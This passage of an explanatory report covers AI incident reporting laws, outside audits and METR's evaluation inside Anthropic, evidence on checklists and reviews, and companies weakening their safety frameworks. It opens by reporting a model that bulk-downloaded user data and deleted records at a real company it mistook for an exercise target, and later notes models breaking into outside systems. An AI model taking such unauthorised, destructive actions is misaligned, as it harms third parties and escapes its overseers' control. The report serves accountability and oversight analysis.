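Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified its target as a real company, but mistakenly treated the company as part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

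Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for the biased reasoning in its training. That isn't unusual, and investigators who insist on one cause tend to stop at the first they find. Several other conditions contributed: one outside partner had built all the exercises, none of the instructions specified which systems the model could attack, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Each condition should have its own entry in a hazard log.

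In response, the company added the exercise it built after the incidents to its pre-release tests and introduced monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has also asked every organisation testing unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It is building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These controls address the same kind of weakness as the filter gap, where a setting for internal use spread to people it wasn't meant for.

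Investigators also need to find out whether the same thing has happened elsewhere. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, first scanning for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then having Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. The search found all four known incidents again, which is a sensible check on the method, but a search that detects only 47 percent of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. Anthropic found nothing else as serious, which makes another such break-in less likely but doesn't rule one out.

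METR is investigating the incidents independently. It has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who can share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. The clinic could ask its outside expert to investigate independently after a serious injury, since the team that wrote the safety case may be reluctant to conclude that the case was wrong.

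### When the law requires a report

California and the EU set deadlines for reporting the most serious incidents.

| Rules | Whom they cover | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, once these duties apply | 15 days after becoming aware of a serious incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
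| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models that have signed it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm |

In California, most reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In the 24-hour cases, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police. "Critical safety incident" covers only deaths and injuries that follow from the theft of a model or loss of control over it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The false tip in Philadelphia almost certainly doesn't qualify. Anthropic may have been slow to tell the police without missing any deadline in the table.

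Investigations often take longer than the deadlines allow, so the organisation has to report before it knows the cause. The EU's rules for high-risk systems let a provider send an incomplete report first and add to it later. They also require the provider to tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. If these rules covered the clinic's sorter, the supplier would have to keep the faulty version intact until it had told the authorities. Sending translated messages to the urgent pile would protect patients in the meantime without destroying the evidence.

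All these deadlines start when someone discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring can take months to notice a problem and still report it on time. A regulator could reduce this advantage by asking for the date of the incident as well as the date of discovery, and by questioning long gaps. The clinic can set its own deadlines without waiting for a law. It could promise to call patients on the day staff find their missed messages, and report to the board each month how many days those messages had waited.

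## Outside audits, standards and law

The clinic's board has so far relied on papers from its own team and on one outside expert. The sorter's supplier may offer stronger-sounding evidence, such as an international certificate or a report from an independent laboratory. Outside checks matter because buyers and regulators can't watch a developer at work, but the people doing the check often answer a narrower question than the buyer assumes.

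### Four kinds of outside check

| Check | What the checkers examine | What a pass tells the clinic | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of a management system | Whether the supplier has procedures for managing AI risks and follows them | Someone is responsible for the risks and keeps records | How many urgent messages the sorter misses |
| Conformity assessment | Whether a product meets legal requirements | The sorter met the rules when the checkers assessed it | Whether it suits this clinic's patients |
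| Audit against the company's own policy | Whether the company did what it promised | The supplier kept its promises | Whether the promises were strong enough |
| Independent evaluation | How one version of a model behaves in tests | The miss rate on the evaluator's messages | How later versions behave, and what staff do with the piles |

The main standard for AI management systems is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. An organisation that wants a certificate must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct what it finds. Auditors from a certification body read the organisation's documents, then check whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

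Auditors see only a sample of a supplier's work. Suppose a supplier made 200 changes to its products last year and skipped its own safety review for ten of them. An auditor who reads 20 change records chosen at random has about a one-in-three chance of seeing none of the ten.

Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. Four months later, its filters against biological weapons stopped working for its contractors and stayed off until April 2026. This doesn't mean the certificate was wrong, because a company can have good procedures and still get a setting wrong. But the certificate doesn't prove to a buyer that any particular safeguard is on.

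Conformity assessment is a check of the product, which may be done by the company that made it. Under the EU AI Act, providers of most listed high-risk systems assess their own systems, sign a declaration and add the CE mark. A *notified body*, an organisation that a government has approved to do such checks, must examine some biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. A clinic can tell whether a notified body took part by looking for its four-digit number after the CE mark.

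An audit against a company's own policy is only as strict as that policy. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. An auditor who found a model without them in January could have reported a breach, but in March the same model might have complied with the policy.

Independent evaluation comes closest to answering the clinic's question, as long as the evaluator uses the clinic's own messages and tests the version the clinic will run. It also goes out of date faster than the other checks, because the system may behave differently after the supplier's next update.

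### Where internal audit ends

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, set out a procedure for auditing an AI system inside the company that builds it in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. It has five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors compare the system's purpose with the company's principles and consider whom it could harm.
2. **Mapping.** They identify the people involved, interview staff and begin an FMEA.
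3. **Collecting documents.** They gather records of the data and the model, and note which ones are missing.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail, concentrating on the risks they have found.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles, write a plan for reducing the risks and file a summary report.

Internal auditors can see training data, abandoned versions and design notes, and they can object while the design is still easy to change. Outsiders rarely get this access in time to do the same. But the company decides what its auditors may examine, whether to carry out their plan and whether to tell anyone outside about it. Raji and colleagues accept that internal auditors may share their employer's interests, and they present internal auditing as one check among several.

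Good internal records make outside checks quicker, but they can't replace them. At the clinic, an internal auditor might discover that the manager never hears about missed messages. If the head of the clinics ignored the report, patients would have no way to find out. An outside auditor could ask for the report and check what happened to each recommendation, which would take much less time than repeating the audit.

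### What the law requires now

| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties began in August 2025; the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 |
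| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US guidance on model risk at banks | Regulators revised it in April 2026; it is not binding |

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. Once they apply, a provider must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. It must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and remove or reduce them through design before relying on instructions and training. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand, and have a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing, data, changes, incidents and accountability.

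A clinic that followed the steps above would already have done most of this. Suppliers may have less reason to hurry, because most systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The clinic can put the same requirements in its contract now.

Developers of general-purpose models can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers that sign this chapter must publish a framework, report on each model's risks to the Commission's AI Office and normally let independent evaluators test the model. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

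SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. They must also disclose how much outsiders took part in assessing the risks, but they don't have to hire an outside auditor.

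Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework. That is at most 0.2% of the revenue that qualifies a company as large. Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to write vague ones, since a promise to "consider" a test is hard to break. SB 53 has inspired similar legislation in New York and Illinois. New York's law sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. New York City's older law on hiring software does require an independent audit, though few employers have published one.

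US banks have had guidance on model risk since 2011. Its central idea is *effective challenge*, in which informed people who didn't build a model look for its weaknesses and have enough influence to get it changed. The revised version is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are changing so fast. It covers a credit-scoring model but probably not a language model that sorts customers' complaints. The exclusion is understandable, but banks are most likely to need guidance on the systems they know least about.

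Federal rules for frontier developers are still proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

### METR inside Anthropic

The most ambitious outside check of 2026 rested on an agreement rather than a law. In September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. The company explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine this private evidence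 and publish their conclusions.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. The METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

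The access let METR test impressions against measurements. Brinsa reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and concluded that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through the audit, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR hadn't reached a conclusion on that question, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a finding. But outsiders still can't verify how much of its computing power goes to safety, and a company that can remove a question partway through has a lot of control over an audit.

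#### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the November report. METR had the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

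Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the confidential details could help rival companies move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, McCandlish also called the details commercially sensitive. METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and warned that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

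METR found that scores on Anthropic's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Readers can see both figures but not much of the other evidence that led most of the team to settle on about two.

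Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a detailed account of which methods speed up research could help rivals speed up theirs and make AI development more dangerous. But publishing that account would also cost Anthropic money, so outsiders can't tell whether it made a particular redaction for safety or commercial reasons. A second evaluator, perhaps from a government institute, could read the full version and state publicly whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions. Anthropic could also release the evidence after a year or two, when it would be less useful to competitors.

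The October agreement gives Anthropic less control. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR staff get company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

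This improves on the right to remove anything non-public, but how much it helps will depend on how Anthropic interprets the categories. If "the design of its models" includes training methods, the next report could lose much the same evidence as the last one did.

#### How independent is METR?

METR is funded by donations. It accepts no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. It discloses conflicts of interest that it can't remove. In the November report, for instance, it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

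SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's oversight of Anthropic isn't enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client would often have to withdraw. SE Gyges adds that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

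METR also faces a conflict of interest familiar from financial auditing, where a firm may not audit accounts it helped prepare. METR developed an early version of the idea behind many companies' safety policies, and its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes continued support for companies writing them. If METR now checks whether Anthropic follows its safety policy, METR may be slow to notice any flaws in the policy's design.

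SE Gyges is right that Anthropic holds the power. METR can't demand a document or stop a release, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. The charge that METR can't be independent looks weaker after November, when METR publicly disputed Anthropic's account of how close it was to a warning threshold and drew attention to the redactions. It did so while acknowledging that it could lose access to companies in future for criticizing redactions. Still, readers can't know which criticisms an evaluator in that position withholds.

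*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an older post, explains that METR hadn't meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. The job that Amodei described in September, which includes checking whether a company keeps its safety commitments, is much closer to an audit. METR staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Readers could use the standard to judge METR's own agreement with Anthropic.

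### Verifying what companies claim

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, advises California on how to carry out SB 53. It starts from the dilemma that governments may lock in bad rules if they write detailed ones now, but people may be hurt if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims.

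The law is better at the first part than the second. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen the network of people who can evaluate models and assess companies, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state must also settle more immediate questions, such as which companies the rules cover and how detailed those companies' frameworks should be. The level of detail matters a great deal because a checker can't tell whether a company has kept a promise if the promise is too vague.

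California could also use what companies withhold. SB 53 lets them remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. If state staff had the skill to understand the full versions, they could review the withheld material on the public's behalf, which nobody outside METR could do for its November report.

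Such staff are hard to find. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives incident reports. These moves show how small the field is, though they don't discredit the report's advice. A strict ban on past ties to AI companies would leave very few qualified evaluators, so it is more realistic to require disclosure and a waiting period before people move between AI companies and evaluation work.

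Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up their own safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which cites unnamed people familiar with the plan. The companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

A common standard would help evaluators compare companies, and the developers know more than anyone about how their tests go wrong, but they would also be choosing the tests they have to pass. The American nuclear industry founded a similar body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Experts from other plants inspect each plant and keep the results confidential. The institute has always worked alongside a government regulator that can shut a plant down, so its members have a strong reason to take criticism seriously. The AI companies'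 body would have no such regulator behind it unless Congress passed one of the pending bills.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the checker | What the public sees | What the checker can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The company | The company | The certificate, but rarely the audit report | Refuse or withdraw the certificate |
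| EU notified body | The provider | The provider, from approved bodies | The CE mark and the body's number | Refuse or withdraw the certificate |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | METR's report, with redactions | Publish criticism |
| Examiners of US national banks | The banks, through fees | The government | Very little, because findings are confidential | Order changes |

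Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors only partly fits. Unlike METR, bank examiners can demand documents and order changes, but they usually can't publish their findings as METR can. A frontier developer could reasonably face both kinds of check, one to force changes and the other to inform the public.

Bank examiners' salaries come from fees the banks pay, but an examiner has little reason to please a particular bank, because the bank can't hire someone else. This suggests that payment alone doesn't ruin an audit. An auditor whom the company both pays and chooses, however, may lose the contract after a critical report.

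Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the effect came from factories no longer choosing their auditors. A judgement about an AI model's hidden intentions is also harder to repeat than a smoke measurement.

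Anthropic's other evaluators will need the same scrutiny as METR. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially. One evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, announced a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help clients use Claude. This gives Accenture a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, so its evaluation reports should disclose how much it earns from the joint group.

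The clinic can avoid most of these problems because it is the customer. It can choose and pay the evaluator itself, and the contract can require the supplier to provide a test copy of every version. The contract should also list beforehand any details the supplier wants to keep secret. The evaluator should be free to tell the board what was missing and whether the verdict depends on it. If the supplier won't accept those terms, the board should count only the tests the clinic ran on its own messages.

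## Evidence on whether formal reviews work

The clinics would spend several hundred hours on analysis, testing and meetings before the sorter handled a live message. An injury that didn't happen leaves no record, so the only way to tell whether that time prevented any is to compare projects that had a review with similar projects that didn't.

### What would count as evidence

The most convincing test would randomly assign projects to a full review or to the company's ordinary process, then count the serious incidents in each group. Suppose 5 percent of unreviewed projects cause a serious incident within a year, and a review halves that. A company would need about 900 projects in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, by the formula the clinic used to compare miss rates. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team handles about 450 cases a year, so it would take four years to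 reach the total of 1,800. It would also have to release half of its riskiest projects without a review, which would be hard to defend. A company could avoid this by introducing a new review step one division at a time, in random order, and comparing the divisions that have it with those still waiting.

Public counts of AI incidents can't show whether formal reviews work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 percent. Over the same period, the share of surveyed businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24 to 11 percent. People were also using AI more, so the rise in incidents doesn't show that policies don't work. If use had doubled, incidents per use would have fallen by 22 percent.

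The count also depends on how widely people search for incidents. These figures come from the AI Incident Database, whose editors check each submission and see mostly English-language news. The OECD's automated monitor, which scans news in many languages, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. The totals mix faults in AI products with crimes that people commit using them, such as romance scams with deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong.

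The same report includes a survey in which 8 percent of organisations reported incidents in both years. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent. This rise is also hard to interpret, because an organisation that starts monitoring its systems will find incidents it used to miss, so a good review process could easily increase the number reported.

### The surgical checklist

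Hospitals have tested a short formal review on a large scale. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist requires the team to stop before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre, and to confirm basic facts aloud each time, such as the patient's identity and the planned operation.

In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues published results from eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent and complications from 11 to 7 percent. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* mistakenly calls this a randomised study. Each hospital compared its patients before and after, so the results include the effects of anything else that changed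 in the meantime. The percentages imply about 56 deaths before and 32 after. Those are small numbers on which to base a worldwide policy, though chance alone would rarely produce such a gap.

In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, after the province began requiring hospitals to report whether they used a surgical checklist. They compared death rates in the three months before and after each hospital adopted the checklist, covering more than 200,000 operations. The rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a drop that chance could explain. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 20 percent to a slight rise, which rules out a halving of deaths but not a modest benefit.

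Different starting points probably explain part of the difference. Ontario's death rate before the checklist was lower than the eight hospitals' rate after it, although the mix of operations also differed. In the 2009 study, deaths at the four hospitals in richer countries fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the other four hospitals.

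The way hospitals introduced the checklist may matter as much. The eight hospitals had volunteered, and local teams trained the staff. Ontario's hospitals were required to use the checklist, and they reported their own near-universal use. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that many teams probably hadn't really used the checklist. That would explain the result, but people who already believe in checklists could use the same argument to excuse any failure.

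Later studies don't settle the matter. The title of one review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, summarizes its findings. In one of those studies, of 6,935 American patients, infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 percent while deaths stayed at about 1 percent. But the researchers reported infection rates overall and for seven specialties. With eight comparisons, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will look significant by accident.

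The Scottish evidence is better because it has a comparison group. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a study of more than five million hospital admissions between 2000 and 2014, which linked the checklist to a 36.6 percent relative fall in surgical deaths. Deaths had barely been falling beforehand, and patients who didn't have surgery showed no similar improvement. However, Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so other parts of the programme may have caused some of the fall.

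On balance, the surgical checklist probably saves lives where teams take it seriously, but it reduces deaths by much less than half in hospitals that are already fairly safe. AI companies can't use even that estimate, because a surgical team repeats the checklist at every operation and learns within weeks whether the patient survived, whereas a frontier laboratory's board may meet a few times a year to consider a catastrophe that has never happened.

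### Software inspections and safety cases

Software inspection is closer to AI review in its subject matter. In a formal inspection, a few colleagues with assigned roles read a program line by line before anyone tests it. Michael Fagan, who developed the method at IBM, reported in 1976 that inspected code had 38 percent fewer errors in later testing than code given only a less formal walk-through. This was a single comparison by the method's inventor, and it measured errors rather than injuries, but it did compare two kinds of review.

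Adam Porter and colleagues ran a stronger test in 1997, on a commercial product that professional developers were building. For each inspection they randomly chose one, two or four reviewers, and one or two teams. None of these choices significantly changed the share of defects that reviewers found, but some combinations made inspections take much longer. So careful reading helps, but a company shouldn't assume that four reviewers will catch more defects than two.

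Safety cases have a longer history but less evidence behind them. Leveson complained in a 2011 paper that most writing on them gives opinions or instructions, not data on whether they work. In a 2017 report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners and set out the evidence for and against seven claimed benefits. Their report helps explain how a safety case might help, but it can't show how many accidents safety cases have prevented. Their effect is hard to isolate because industries usually adopt them after a disaster, when they are also changing their equipment, training and regulators.

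### Do AI companies keep their promises?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of AI teams with and without structured review. Google's STPA pilot comes closest, but its engineers judged in hindsight which incidents they would have prevented. Researchers have mostly checked whether companies do what they promised, which is easier but less informative because a company can keep a promise that does not improve safety.

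Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the commitments they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They split eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and checked each against what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

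A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so the company may have acted without disclosing it. Most of the commitments didn't require publication, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. The low scores are still a problem because the public can't tell whether a company kept its work private or neglected its commitments.

Safety frameworks make more specific promises, so breaches are easier to allege. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes several cases found by the Midas Project, a watchdog group.

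| Company | Alleged breach | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for hacking ability, without the safeguards against misalignment that the rating called for | The wording was ambiguous, and the safeguards apply only if the model can also work alone for long periods |
| Google | Upgraded Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which more than doubled an earlier model's score on a reasoning test, without publishing a new risk evaluation | The earlier evaluations still applied, and further unpublished ones had found it safe |
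| xAI | Barred models that lie more than half the time on a test of honesty, then a week later released one that scored 71.9 percent | The model was for coding, so the limit didn't apply |

The xAI case is the clearest because the rule included a number. The other two depend on how one interprets a sentence, and no independent body exists to settle the disagreement before a model is released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reached a similar view of the whole field, describing the frameworks' effectiveness as uncertain and outside checks on compliance as limited.

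*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of the frameworks on 65 criteria. A company with the median score could triple it, to 54 percent, by adopting the best practice of every competitor.

The most recent broad rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute called for a pause in AI development in 2023, and some of its reviewers are outspoken critics of the companies, so the ranking may be more trustworthy than the grades.

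A good grade on the AI Safety Index doesn't necessarily mean that a company's models do less harm. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grades, yet both have disclosed that their models broke into outside systems in 2026. Both also have some of the most capable agents and publish more about their failures than most rivals do, and either could explain the disclosures. Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations.

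### Reviews that turn into paperwork

The most common complaint about formal reviews is that people learn to produce the documents without doing the thinking. The Nimrod's safety case is an example, and if Leape is right, so are many of Ontario's checklists. OpenAI's launch review of the flattering GPT-4o update had a different problem. Testers did raise a doubt, but the company had no rule requiring it to weigh that doubt when deciding whether to launch.

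Defenders of reviews can fairly reply that this is an argument only against bad reviews, but that is little help to an organisation that can't tell whether its own reviews are good. It can check by measuring how often reviews change something, including how many projects the board sends back, how many safeguards teams add as a result, and how many objections come from people outside the team. Counting completed forms won't help, since Ontario's hospitals reported excellent figures. If a board has approved 50 projects in a row without conditions, the teams may be excellent, but it is more likely that the board isn't reading the papers.

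The clinic could also test its board directly. Before a practice meeting, someone could take an old safety case, remove the evidence that the messaging software keeps the urgent marks on messages, and see whether anyone notices. If three boards in a group of clinics each miss the gap, the group has some evidence, after an afternoon's work, that its reviews overlook such gaps. Board members should know that these tests happen, but not when.

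### Companies that write and loosen their own rules

AI companies can revise the safety rules they write for themselves. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75 percent were weakened, removed or moved to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If each of those counts as a strengthening, the share falls to just under half of all changes.

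Companies published explanations for eight of the revisions, but these left out 30 percent of the changes and described another 34 percent only in general terms. Companies were more open about strengthening commitments than about weakening them. For instance, Google DeepMind removed the example "2x" from its threshold for AI that speeds up research while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Without a number in Anthropic's threshold, METR and Anthropic could not have argued over 1.97 versus 2.

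Zhu did the coding with help from Claude models, and no second person checked the coding independently, so the exact percentages could change. The examples are easier to verify because Zhu released the texts.

The most important case is Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision, which dropped the promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Zhu found 86 substantive changes in it, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one and 26 were additions. Gallagher reports that Anthropic had also written a separate, thinner document to comply with California's SB 53. The company can therefore break its more detailed policy without breaking that law.

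In Anthropic's defence, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design its original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think the company gave in, but anyone whose test result could halt a multibillion-dollar project has a reason to want a low score. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, argued that Anthropic couldn't bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead".

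Karnofsky's point is a good reason to have someone else run the tests, but a weaker reason to drop the rule. Kaplan's is stronger, but it supports applying the same rule to everyone, which Dario Amodei now asks for. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei, in the November essay announcing the delay, called for mandatory outside testing. He also wants to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This resembles the promise Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would also bind Anthropic's rivals.

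Gallagher suggests copying financial accounting, where an expert body writes the standards and a government regulator oversees it. The policy writer Dean Ball doubts that officials can write good technical rules while the technology changes so fast. Zhu proposes the more modest step of making companies list every substantive change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This wouldn't stop a company from loosening its rules, but it would cost almost nothing and journalists would know where to look.

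### When the launch date wins

Companies may set aside even a good rule when a launch is due. David Robinson, who formerly led OpenAI's safety reports, also criticised the company's basic method. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his view that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as systems become more capable. According to The News International, he wants rigour like that of a nuclear plant. OpenAI responds that it continues to improve its safeguards.

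Trial and error suits a product like the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI could withdraw within days. It is much less suitable for an agent that can break into another company's systems, because the victims haven't agreed to the trial and nobody can take back the stolen data. Robinson seems right on this point, whatever OpenAI's culture is really like.

Others share Robinson's worry about the pressure. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development.

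The pauses of 2026 show that companies sometimes pause despite commercial pressure. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its stock market debut, when it had strong reasons to reassure investors. But the delay was short enough for the company to afford, so it doesn't show what the company would do if safety required a year.

### What delay costs

Reviews also do harm when they hold back something useful. If the clinic's receptionists miss three urgent messages a week and the sorter would miss one, a two-week review leads to four extra delays. Suppose a faulty sorter would miss ten a week, seven more than the receptionists, and run for ten weeks before staff noticed. Catching it in review would prevent 70 delays, so the review is worth the wait if it has more than about a 6 percent chance of catching such a fault. A chance that high seems likely for a new model from an untested supplier,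 but not for a security patch.

Frontier developers face the same calculation with much vaguer numbers. Amodei argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. Amodei still wants the industry to slow down enough to manage the risks.

People disagree about how much time a delay gains. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Research can continue with existing models in the meantime. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the group's response to Amodei, says the announcement is a step in the right direction but doesn't go far enough.

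Waiting periods delay superintelligence more, because they apply to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model of AI progress to study a rule requiring companies to wait before using a new model for their own AI research. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted, delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. These results depend on the same modeling assumptions as the two-to-three-day estimate, so they don't independently confirm it.

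Such small numbers weaken the arguments on both sides. Anyone who accepts them can't claim that six weeks would give China the lead or delay a cure for long. But a delay of a few days doesn't improve safety by itself, and its value depends on what Anthropic's engineers fix in the six weeks.

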